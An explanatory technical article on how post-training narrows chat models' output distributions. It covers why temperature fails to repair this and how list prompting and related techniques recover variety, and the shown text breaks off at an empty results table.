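# Prompting techniques that recover base-model output distributions from aligned chat models

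## Base models, chat models and what it means to recover a distribution

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. To build a chat model, developers usually first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. The further training tends to make the answers less varied. Where the base model would spread its probability over many acceptable replies, the chat model often gives nearly the same reply each time it gets the same prompt. Several kinds of prompt recover part of the lost variety without retraining.

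Random numbers show the effect plainly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. The model answered 42 in 78% of them. Only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared, where a fair generator would produce about 87. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model never gave it, but answered 37 in 52% of calls. Other chat models favour different numbers, some much more strongly than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% and produced 59 different numbers.

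### From next-token probabilities to whole answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

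p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

To produce an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model emits an end marker. Each call is one draw from a distribution over complete answers. Direct prompting, the baseline for every technique in this field, means requesting one answer per call and repeating the call. Counting the results gives an estimate of the distribution. Strings with the same content, such as "California", "California." and "I'd pick California", need to be counted together, because the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it.

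The temperature setting changes the token probabilities before sampling. The software divides every logit by the temperature T, so a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values make the most likely token more probable, and near zero the software picks it almost every time. Higher values flatten the distribution.

Raising the temperature works poorly as a fix for repetitive answers when one token's logit is far above the others. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two options in a 70/30 ratio and found a gap of 14.75 between the two logits. At T = 1, that gap means odds of about 2.5 million to one. At T = 2, the highest value the interface allows, the odds are still about 1,600 to one. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

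Raising the temperature also makes tokens that make no sense in context more likely. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) raised the temperature of chat versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, until their next-token distributions were at least as spread out as the base model's. The chat models' random integers were still less uniform than the base model's, and the higher temperature put more probability on invalid answers.

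### What each stage of training does

Pretraining produces the base model, a language model trained only to predict text. At each position in a very large body of text, the training procedure penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Matching the frequencies of continuations in the text keeps this penalty low. If a certain kind of passage continues with one word 30% of the time, the best probability for that word is 0.3. A model that put all its probability on the most common continuation would incur a large penalty whenever another one appeared.

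Post-training covers everything after that, and its product is the chat model, which papers also call an aligned or instruction-tuned model. It commonly has three stages, though recipes differ:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example conversations that contain good answers.
- Preference optimization uses comparisons in which a person, or another model, picks the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to these comparisons and then trains the chat model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.
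- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards pays out when an automatic check succeeds, for instance when a mathematical answer is correct.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the RLHF objective in its standard form:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model such as the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. The KL term, defined below, pulls the model back towards the reference's spread of answers. The reward term pulls it towards high-scoring answers, and each answer's score is independent of the model's outputs on other calls.

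Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few outputs even though many would be acceptable (the mode of a distribution is its most probable value). Jang and colleagues found that one open model, OLMo-2, sampled less faithfully after each successive post-training stage, so no single stage accounts for the narrowing.

### Measuring spread and distance

Entropy measures how spread out one distribution is. For a distribution P over answers a, it is

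H(P) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n answers are equally likely. The natural logarithm gives entropy in units called nats.

Total variation distance (TV) compares two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A TV of 0.2 means that turning P into Q requires moving a fifth of the probability.

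KL divergence measures how badly Q approximates P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

For example, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rounded results correspond to 196, 3 and 1 answers in 200 calls, or shares of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The absolute differences from the target are 0.48, 0.285 and 0.195. They add up to 0.96, and the TV is half that, 0.48. The table compares this result with two invented distributions and gives the KL from the target to each row.

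| Distribution | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | TV from target | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o's answers | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Target in reverse | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Entropy alone can show that answers have become more varied, but not that they have become more accurate. The reversed distribution has exactly the same entropy as the target but makes the wrong answer common. Equal shares have more entropy than the target, which is an error here.

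KL also depends on direction. It is 1.30 from the target to GPT-4o's answers and 0.60 from GPT-4o's answers to the target. If C had never come up in the 200 calls, the 1.30 would have become infinite, because C has nonzero probability under the target but would have had none in the observed answers. TV would barely have changed. A very large KL can therefore result merely from rare answers missing from the sample.

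### Four goals that share one name

Papers and users mean quite different things by recovering a model's diversity. The request "Name a US state" illustrates the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that chat models prompted directly keep returning a few states, such as California and Texas.

**More variety** means that repeated calls differ more often. Entropy measures this, as do scores of how dissimilar two texts are. The answers don't have to be right, so a model that started sometimes answering Toronto would score higher.

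**Wider coverage** means that more of the valid answers appear. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measures it by generating 100 answers, discarding the invalid ones and counting the distinct answers that remain. If the task is to name a US state, the maximum count is 50. Toronto would be discarded, and Ohio would count once however often it appeared.

**Faithful draws from a stated target** must produce each answer at a particular frequency. The user might ask for every state with equal probability, or for states in proportion to population, and the frequencies over many calls should match that request. Sorensen and colleagues treat distributional alignment as distinct from coverage because it involves a target probability for each answer.

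**Matching the base model** means reproducing the distribution it would have produced, including its mistakes and its preference for often-mentioned states. The prompt does not state this target distribution, so someone has to sample or estimate it.

One prompt can succeed at coverage and fail at matching the base model. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a complete list of states, the result was uniform, with a KL divergence of 0.00 from equal shares. That is ideal for coverage, and for a user who wants each state with equal chance. But the list was 0.44 away from the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, an open collection of web text that served as a stand-in for pretraining data. When they asked GPT-4.1 to write a probability beside each state, the written probabilities came within 0.13 of the RedPajama frequencies and were 0.35 away from equal shares. (These are probabilities that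 the model wrote down, averaged over ten trials. Someone would still have to draw from them to get answers with those frequencies.)

Matching a stated distribution can also conflict with matching the base model, because base models sample imperfectly too. West and Potts asked for random integers from 0 to 10 and found that 7 was the most common answer from both the base model and the chat models, though by a much smaller margin in the base model. Jang and colleagues asked three base models to sample from two uneven distributions over five options, and the answers missed the targets by a total variation distance of 0.30 to 0.37. A prompt that perfectly restored the base model's behaviour would restore these errors too, which is useful for studying what pretraining left in the weights but not for getting accurate random samples.

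### Which base distribution?

Anyone with a base model's weights can sample from it, but the distribution they get depends on how they frame the question, because a base model continues documents. After the bare line "Name a US state" it may well produce a state, but a second quiz question, a row of multiple-choice options or a forum reply would also be plausible. A researcher who wants answers has to write the question into a passage where an answer naturally comes next, such as a geography quiz, a travel diary or a shipping form. There is no reason to expect each state to appear with the same frequency in all of these. The researcher measures p(y | f(q)), where q is the question and f is the framing that turns it into text, and no choice of f obviously gives *the* base distribution.

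Experimenters frame their prompts differently. West and Potts give the base model raw text without chat formatting, and they note that it often needs an instruction "framed more contextually than as a direct command". They also discard outputs that do not parse as answers, so their results are conditional on the base model giving an answer. Jang and colleagues put three worked question-and-answer pairs before the test question to distinguish a failure to follow the instruction from a failure to sample. Worked examples make the output usable, but they also carry information that can shift the frequencies under study.

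A prompt's framing can even make a base model look collapsed. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports an experiment in which three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters completed metaphors of the form "X is a Y". The metaphor to complete was given alone, after examples, or after the word "Sure!", as an assistant might begin. According to the paper, prompting alone can reveal convergence in base models. If so, a base model has the spread that people hope to recover only under some framings.

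A base model and its chat version have different natural prompt formats, which complicates comparing them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a design that gives the base model a document-style opening and the chat model an ordinary instruction, with the same first words for both. Each model gets its natural format, but the format changes along with the weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) instead gives both models unfinished sentences, on the grounds that either kind of model can complete them. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) runs base and chat models each with and without the chat template (the markup that divides a conversation into turns), so it can separate the effects of format and training.

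Jang and colleagues measured mean TV over five target distributions. The chat version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.54 in its chat template and 0.46 in the base model's format with three examples, while the base model scored 0.20. Switching to the base model's format closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the two models. For OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning, changing the format made almost no difference.

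Averaging over framings reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) averages its base-model evaluations over several prompts and both orders of the answer options, because individual prompts often produced a strong ordering bias. The average still depends on which prompts go into it. A claim that a technique recovers the base distribution is therefore incomplete without the framing that produced the reference distribution, which is the distribution the researcher compares the outputs against.

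### The families of technique

All of the following leave the weights alone and change only the prompt.

- List prompting asks for several different answers in one call and then draws one of them at random.
- Verbalized sampling asks for several answers, each with a verbalized probability, which is a probability that the model writes out as text.
- Seed-string prompting has the model base its choice on a piece of random text, which either the user supplies or the model writes first.
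- Persona prompting describes a different speaker or respondent on each call.
- Varied wording rephrases the question, or reorders its options, from one call to the next.
- Few-shot and continuation framing places examples before the question, or lays the task out as a document to continue, so that the input resembles pretraining text more than a chat.

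## How post-training narrows a model's outputs

All of these prompts work on models whose weights post-training has already changed. Comparisons between base models and their chat versions show how much variety the outputs lose. The cause is less settled, and proposed explanations include the preferences of the people who rate answers, the reward objective itself, and supervised fine-tuning.

### Base models against their chat versions

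West and Potts compared the Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with post-trained versions of the same models. These were Meta's chat version and three stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe: after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning. Each model produced 1,500 valid random integers from 0 to 10. On the chi-squared statistic, which grows as counts depart from their expected values, the chat models were roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base model, or more. Meta's version was the most skewed and answered 7 most of the time. The Tulu model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least skewed of the chat models. The 70-billion-parameter models, including the base model, were less uniform than the 8-billion ones.

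The frequencies evened out when the prompt asked for ten integers in one reply. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models then came closer to uniform than the base model did. But their sequences weren't random. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, as the base models' sequences did, while the chat models' sequences most often contained none.

This kind of predictability hurts a model in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's next-token probabilities and countered its most likely move. A player who chose uniformly at random would break even. The larger base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, and the larger chat models' by 21 to 50 points. In a hide-and-seek game with the same kind of opponent, a uniform player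 would finish 71 points ahead. The larger base model finished 51 points ahead, its best chat version finished 6 points ahead, and the other three chat versions finished at least 30 points behind.

Post-training also narrows longer text. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 each continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. An account of Hopper, a computing pioneer, could begin in many ways. When Mohammadi mapped the completions by meaning, the chat model's formed distinct clusters, while the base model's were scattered. When Mohammadi steered the chat model's text away from its usual account partway through, the continuation drifted back to it. The paper compares these clusters to attractor states, which a physical system returns to after a disturbance.

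In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues found repetition on a much broader set of requests, 26,000 open-ended queries from real users. Single models repeated themselves, but the more pronounced effect was that different models gave strikingly similar answers. This similarity between models is weaker evidence about post-training than a comparison with base models, because models trained on similar web text might resemble one another anyway.

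Jang and colleagues measured accuracy as well as spread. They gave base and chat models from three families five target distributions and made 200 calls for each. Two of the distributions covered two options and the other three covered five.

| Model | Post-training | Base model, mean TV from target | Chat model, mean TV from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization | 0.19 | 0.34 |
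| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Supervised fine-tuning, with no RLHF | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Several stages, including DPO | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models are poor samplers themselves, with a mean total variation distance (TV) of about 0.20 from the target distribution. Post-training usually makes this worse, but there are exceptions. On a 70/30 choice between two options, the Llama chat model had a TV of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

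Mistral's developers describe its chat version as a product of supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, yet it still sampled much less accurately than its base model. So reward models alone can't explain every case of the collapse.

### How a reward can sharpen the base distribution

The best-developed explanation involves reward models and starts from the RLHF objective, which is reward minus a KL penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show that this objective has an exact solution. They interpret the solution as a Bayesian update in which the reference model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

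For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Putting this in place of r(y) in the sum cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

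β ln Z − β KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

Two answers with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the reference model. If ten jokes are equally good, perfect optimization of this objective changes their relative frequencies only if the reward model scores them differently.

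Zhang and colleagues propose that human taste breaks it. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. If raters favour conventional wording, a reward model that learns from their choices will favour it too. A base model's probability for a text is a reasonable proxy for how conventional the text is, so Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

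r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Because ε is the same for every answer, it disappears into the constant Z. The α term does not. Dividing it by β and exponentiating gives

exp( α ln π_ref / β ) = π_ref^(α/β)

which multiplies the π_ref already in the solution. The optimum becomes

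π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, so the trained model's distribution over those answers is the reference distribution raised to the power γ and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose three equally good answers have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum, 0.160, gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. A γ of 10 nearly eliminates the two less likely answers.

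| γ | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

Sharpening makes the base model's most likely output even more likely without changing how the outputs rank. This fits the finding that 7 is the most common random integer from both the Llama base model and its chat versions. In the formula, the strength of the effect also depends on β. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, so the same preference for typical text changes it little, while a model with a small β changes a great deal.

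Real differences in reward can concentrate the distribution even without typicality bias. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.3 higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e³, or about 20. Zhang and colleagues' argument matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good and a small bias can determine which one the model gives.

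### Do raters prefer typical text?

To test for a positive α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with identical correctness scores. Then they computed the average log-probability per token of every response under two large open base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted

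P(response i gets the higher helpfulness score) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−αΔ) )

where Δ is the average log-probability of response i minus that of its rival. If raters were indifferent to typicality, α would be near zero. The fitted values were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving Δ from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raised the chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. A second fit on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as an extra variable, gave slightly lower values of 0.46 and 0.49.

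These numbers can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens, while the test used an average per token. If two replies are each 100 tokens long, the difference between their averages is a hundredth of the difference between their totals, so a coefficient of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the unconverted coefficient gives a γ of 6.7, which would produce severe collapse, while the converted one gives 1.06, which would produce almost none. No single conversion factor works for replies of different lengths. The test supports the claim that α is positive, but it doesn't establish how large the sharpening is.

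A positive α could also come from raters who want clear answers and have no bias towards the familiar. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may well give clearer prose a higher probability.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at four other preference datasets, using five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness scores, so they used a cruder check, measuring how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability. In samples of 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the rate was 54% to 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Without a control for correctness, some of the excess may only mean that better answers are also more probable. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that result reflects a model's choices rather than human psychology.

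West and Potts tested taste more directly with a small poetry contest. They collected four-line poems on four everyday topics from the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of its chat versions, then had people compare the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or preference. The base model wrote the poem ranked most original on every topic, but never the one ranked most pleasant. Preference rankings correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. With only five poems per model on each topic, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the HelpSteer result. A reward model trained on these judgments would be unlikely to learn to favour unusual poems.

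### Causes that need no taste for the typical

Reward maximization can collapse a model's outputs even when the ratings are unbiased. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or answers if several tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward diversity.

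Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that training can also separate tied answers. They study a simplified learner that picks one of several outcomes and follows the gradient of expected reward. In that setting, the log of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. An outcome's own probability multiplies its update, so an outcome that is already common gains faster than an equally good rare one.

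In the earlier example, suppose answers A and B, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, earn a reward of 1, and C, with probability 0.2, earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. Their updates are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though the two are equally good. This drift requires a worse answer, because if all three earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities wouldn't change. The drift slows as worse answers become rarer, because the average reward rises and the advantages of A and B shrink.

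Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid world with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in language-model training, concentrated most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploration. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had occurred, the learner covered all four. However, a grid world is very different from a language model, and this analysis of the learning process omits the KL penalty. With the penalty, the exact optimum preserves the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers. Sinha and colleagues reply that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it. Whether outputs collapse would then depend on the penalty's strength, β, and on how near training gets to the optimum.

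A single reward score also can't show disagreement, such as when someone loves an odd joke that most people dislike. In part of their study, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent human annotations for each example. They found that reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the annotators, even when the responses were of comparable overall quality.

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for a large part of the narrowing, even though it involves no reward. It uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Pretraining text contains many ways of continuing similar passages, whereas a fine-tuning set is far smaller and often has one polished answer per request. A model that matched the frequencies in such a set exactly would still be narrower than its base model. A fine-tuned model may also overfit, memorizing particular answers and giving too little probability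 to others.

Zhang and colleagues scored how much poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 differed in meaning at successive stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the total loss occurred before training on preference comparisons began. Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as one cause that adds to others, and these figures support that view. The people or models that write the fine-tuning answers may also favour conventional text, but the HelpSteer test doesn't measure that.

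On the sampling task, the loss of accuracy is spread more evenly across training stages. Jang and colleagues tested each stage of OLMo-2, whose developers released every checkpoint. Mean TV from the targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, and the last stage added 0.03. Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so these figures don't show what DPO alone would do to a base model.

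Jang and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened Qwen2.5's mean TV, while further training without the focus on instructions did not. The original base model scored 0.203, and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training the same base model on trillions more tokens, mostly of code, scored slightly better than the original, at 0.168.

Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of post-training directly. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's weights to get the update made by post-training, then added between 0% and 125% of this update to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. The table gives the mean TV and the probability each model put on its most likely answer, averaged over the five tasks.

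| Share of update added | OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning: TV | Top answer | Qwen2.5 chat model: TV | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.50 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1.00 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

Each extra portion of the update made sampling worse, except the first quarter of the OLMo-2 update, which made almost no difference. The top answer's probability rose at every step in both models. This is the cleanest evidence that the change lies in the weights, because only the weights varied. The chat template can add to the problem, as it did for Qwen2.5, but it can't explain this trend, which appeared under one fixed prompt in the base model's format.

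Jang and colleagues made all of these base-and-chat comparisons on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had no matching base models for the largest commercial models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### Why a higher temperature seldom repairs the damage

Sharpening has the same form as sampling at a low temperature, since a temperature of 1/γ raises probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. For a set of equally useful answers, a temperature of γ should in principle reverse the sharpening, because raising π_ref^γ to the power 1/γ gives back π_ref.

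However, this works only if the temperature rescales the probabilities of whole answers. Sampling software rescales the probabilities one token at a time, which produces a different distribution over answers.

For example, suppose a base model tells one stock joke half the time and each of ten other jokes 5% of the time. The ten share an opening word that the stock joke doesn't use. With γ at 2, post-training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, so the stock joke rises from 50% to 91% and the other ten share the remaining 9%. A temperature of 2 on whole jokes would take square roots and restore the original distribution exactly. A temperature of 2 on tokens applies first to the opening word, where it changes the odds from 91 to 9 to about 76 to 24. The ten jokes are equally likely after their shared opening word, so the later tokens don't change that split, and the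 model still tells the stock joke about 76% of the time.

For one-token answers this complication disappears, but the required temperature can be absurdly high. To turn a gap between two logits into chosen odds, the temperature has to be

T = gap / ln(odds)

This formula gives the temperature of about 17 for GPT-4o's 70/30 choice as 14.75 / ln(7/3), where 14.75 is the gap between the two options. Jang and colleagues found that the instruction itself had widened the gap, which was only 6.50 without it. The request for 70% A apparently pushed GPT-4o toward answering A.

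No single temperature would work for every request either. In a three-way choice where the top two options should have had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the gap was 3.75, and the formula gives a temperature of about 7. In a five-way choice with 0.4 and 0.3 at the top, the gap exceeded 16, which requires a temperature of at least 56. When Jang and colleagues requested an even split between two numbers, the gap was 9.21, and no finite temperature produces exactly even odds from unequal logits.

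Temperatures this high would also make irrelevant tokens much more probable. If 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 30 below the leading answer's, their combined probability is negligible at T = 1. At T = 17, each has about 17% of the leading answer's weight, and together they outweigh it by some 17,000 to one, so the output would be noise. The invalid answers that West and Potts got at higher temperatures were a milder version of this.

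Raising the temperature within the range that providers allow brings only small gains. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 13 opinion-survey questions in the role of 100 different people and compared the totals with real survey results. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the mean total variation distance (TV) from 0.479 to 0.463. Varying the order of the answer options between calls at temperature 1.0 reduced it by about 0.064 on the same questions, four times as much.

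## Asking for a list and drawing from it

Temperature rescales the probabilities a model computes for one prompt. A request for several answers is a different prompt, so the probabilities themselves change. List prompting has four steps:

1. Ask for k different answers in one call, such as five jokes about coffee.
2. Split the reply into its separate items.
3. Draw one item with an ordinary random number generator, giving each the same chance.
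4. Make a new call for the next answer.

The draw from the list has to happen outside the model, because the chat model samples badly when asked to pick an item at random.

Experimenters often keep all k items instead of drawing one, because this yields more answers per call. An answer's expected share is the same either way, but the pooled answers aren't independent. If five answers are equally likely, each appears about 10 times, plus or minus 3, in 50 independent draws. In ten lists that each name all five, every answer appears exactly 10 times, which is too regular to simulate independent people or events.

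### Why later items differ from earlier ones

A model writes a list from left to right, so the items it has already written are part of the input for the next one. The probability of item i is

p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the request for a list. With direct prompting, every call starts again from x alone.

*SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4 put 87% of its probability on California when asked to name a US state. At that rate, five separate calls would all return California about half the time. A list of different states can include California only once. If the other 49 states keep their odds relative to one another, each becomes about 7.7 times as likely (1/0.13) to come next once California is on the list.

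*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) cites mode collapse as a reason to generate several readings of an ambiguous question in one call. Separate calls should also produce different readings if those readings have comparable probability, but mode collapse can keep this from happening. In a path-finding exercise in *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), calls that requested one path each found 11 distinct paths and then almost nothing new. Calls that requested 5 or 10 paths found paths that the single-path calls had missed.

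### The 1/k ceiling

Because the items on a list are all different, the method distorts frequencies in a predictable way. An answer a can come out of the draw only if it is on the list, and it then has one chance in k. Its final probability is

q(a) = P(a is on the list) / k

A probability can't exceed 1, so q(a) can't exceed 1/k. With five items, no answer can come up more than 20% of the time, however many calls the user makes.

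Suppose a base model gives answer A 70% of the time and B, C, D and E 10%, 8%, 7% and 5%. The table compares this distribution with that of a chat model whose post-training has cubed and rescaled the probabilities (γ = 3), and with draws from a list that always contains all five answers.

| Answer | Base model | Chat model, direct prompting | Draw from a five-item list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 99.4% | 20% |
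| B | 10% | 0.3% | 20% |
| C | 8% | 0.1% | 20% |
| D | 7% | 0.1% | 20% |
| E | 5% | 0.04% | 20% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.61 |
| TV from base model | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The list restores variety and overshoots. By total variation distance it is further from the base model than the collapsed chat model is. No choice of other items would help, because A alone has to lose 50 percentage points. In general, the distance from a base distribution p is at least

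Σ max( 0, p(a) − 1/k )

Even a two-item list limits A to 50%, which leaves a distance of at least 0.20.

Lists do much better when the base distribution is fairly even. In the earlier three-answer example, a γ of 3 sharpened base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Suppose a two-item list works like two draws from the sharpened distribution without replacement. The three answers then appear in 98%, 78% and 24% of lists, and picking one of the two items at random halves these figures to give final probabilities of 0.49, 0.39 and 0.12. The distance from the base model falls from 0.28 to 0.09. A three-item list would always contain all three answers, so the distance would rise to 0.17.

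That example depends on the lists varying from call to call. Zhang and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the model has collapsed so far that it writes the same list every time. Each of the k items on the list then has probability 1/k and every other answer has probability zero, whatever the base model's frequencies were.

When one joke is drawn at random from a list of five different jokes, each has a 20% chance. Leaving the word "different" out of the request may not raise that limit, since chat models tend to avoid repeats anyway. But if two of the five happen to be the same joke in different words, that joke has a 40% chance of being drawn.

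### Lists, follow-up requests and separate calls

Two variants spread the list over several calls. In multi-turn prompting, the user asks for one answer at a time within the same conversation. In iterative sampling, each call starts a new conversation, with a prompt that lists all the earlier answers and asks for a new one. Both let the user control the number of answers, which a model can get wrong when it writes a list. Both also limit the share any one answer can have. In a conversation of 30 turns without repeats, no answer can make up more than a thirtieth of the total.

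In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared separate calls with two alternatives: a single-call list and iterative sampling. They tested five Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.6, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that each have one right answer but several valid routes to it. They measured variety as the share of distinct arithmetic steps in each set of solutions. For every model, this share was higher with both alternatives (56% to 65% for lists and 56% to 80% for iterative sampling) than with separate calls (31% to 48%).

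The comparison somewhat favors the lists because they contained fewer usable solutions, and a smaller set has fewer chances to repeat a step. Troshin and colleagues expected five solutions per problem from separate calls and from iterative sampling, but their list prompt didn't specify a number, and the models wrote only 2.3 to 3.9 usable solutions. Iterative sampling is the fairer test because it yielded about as many solutions as separate calls. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it yielded slightly more (4.9 against 4.2), and the share of distinct steps still rose from 35% to 80%.

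Accuracy mostly stayed near 90%, but iterative sampling lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94% to 73%, and the list prompt lowered a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's from 89% to 73%. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the lost quality to failures in extracting the answers. Their experiment measured variety, but not whether different solution methods appeared at the base model's frequencies.

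Zhang and colleagues tested asking for lists in creative writing. For each prompt, they collected 30 texts in 30 separate calls, in six lists of five, or in 30 turns of one conversation. The scores below measure how much the texts differ in meaning, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100.

| Model | Task | Direct prompting | Lists of five | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
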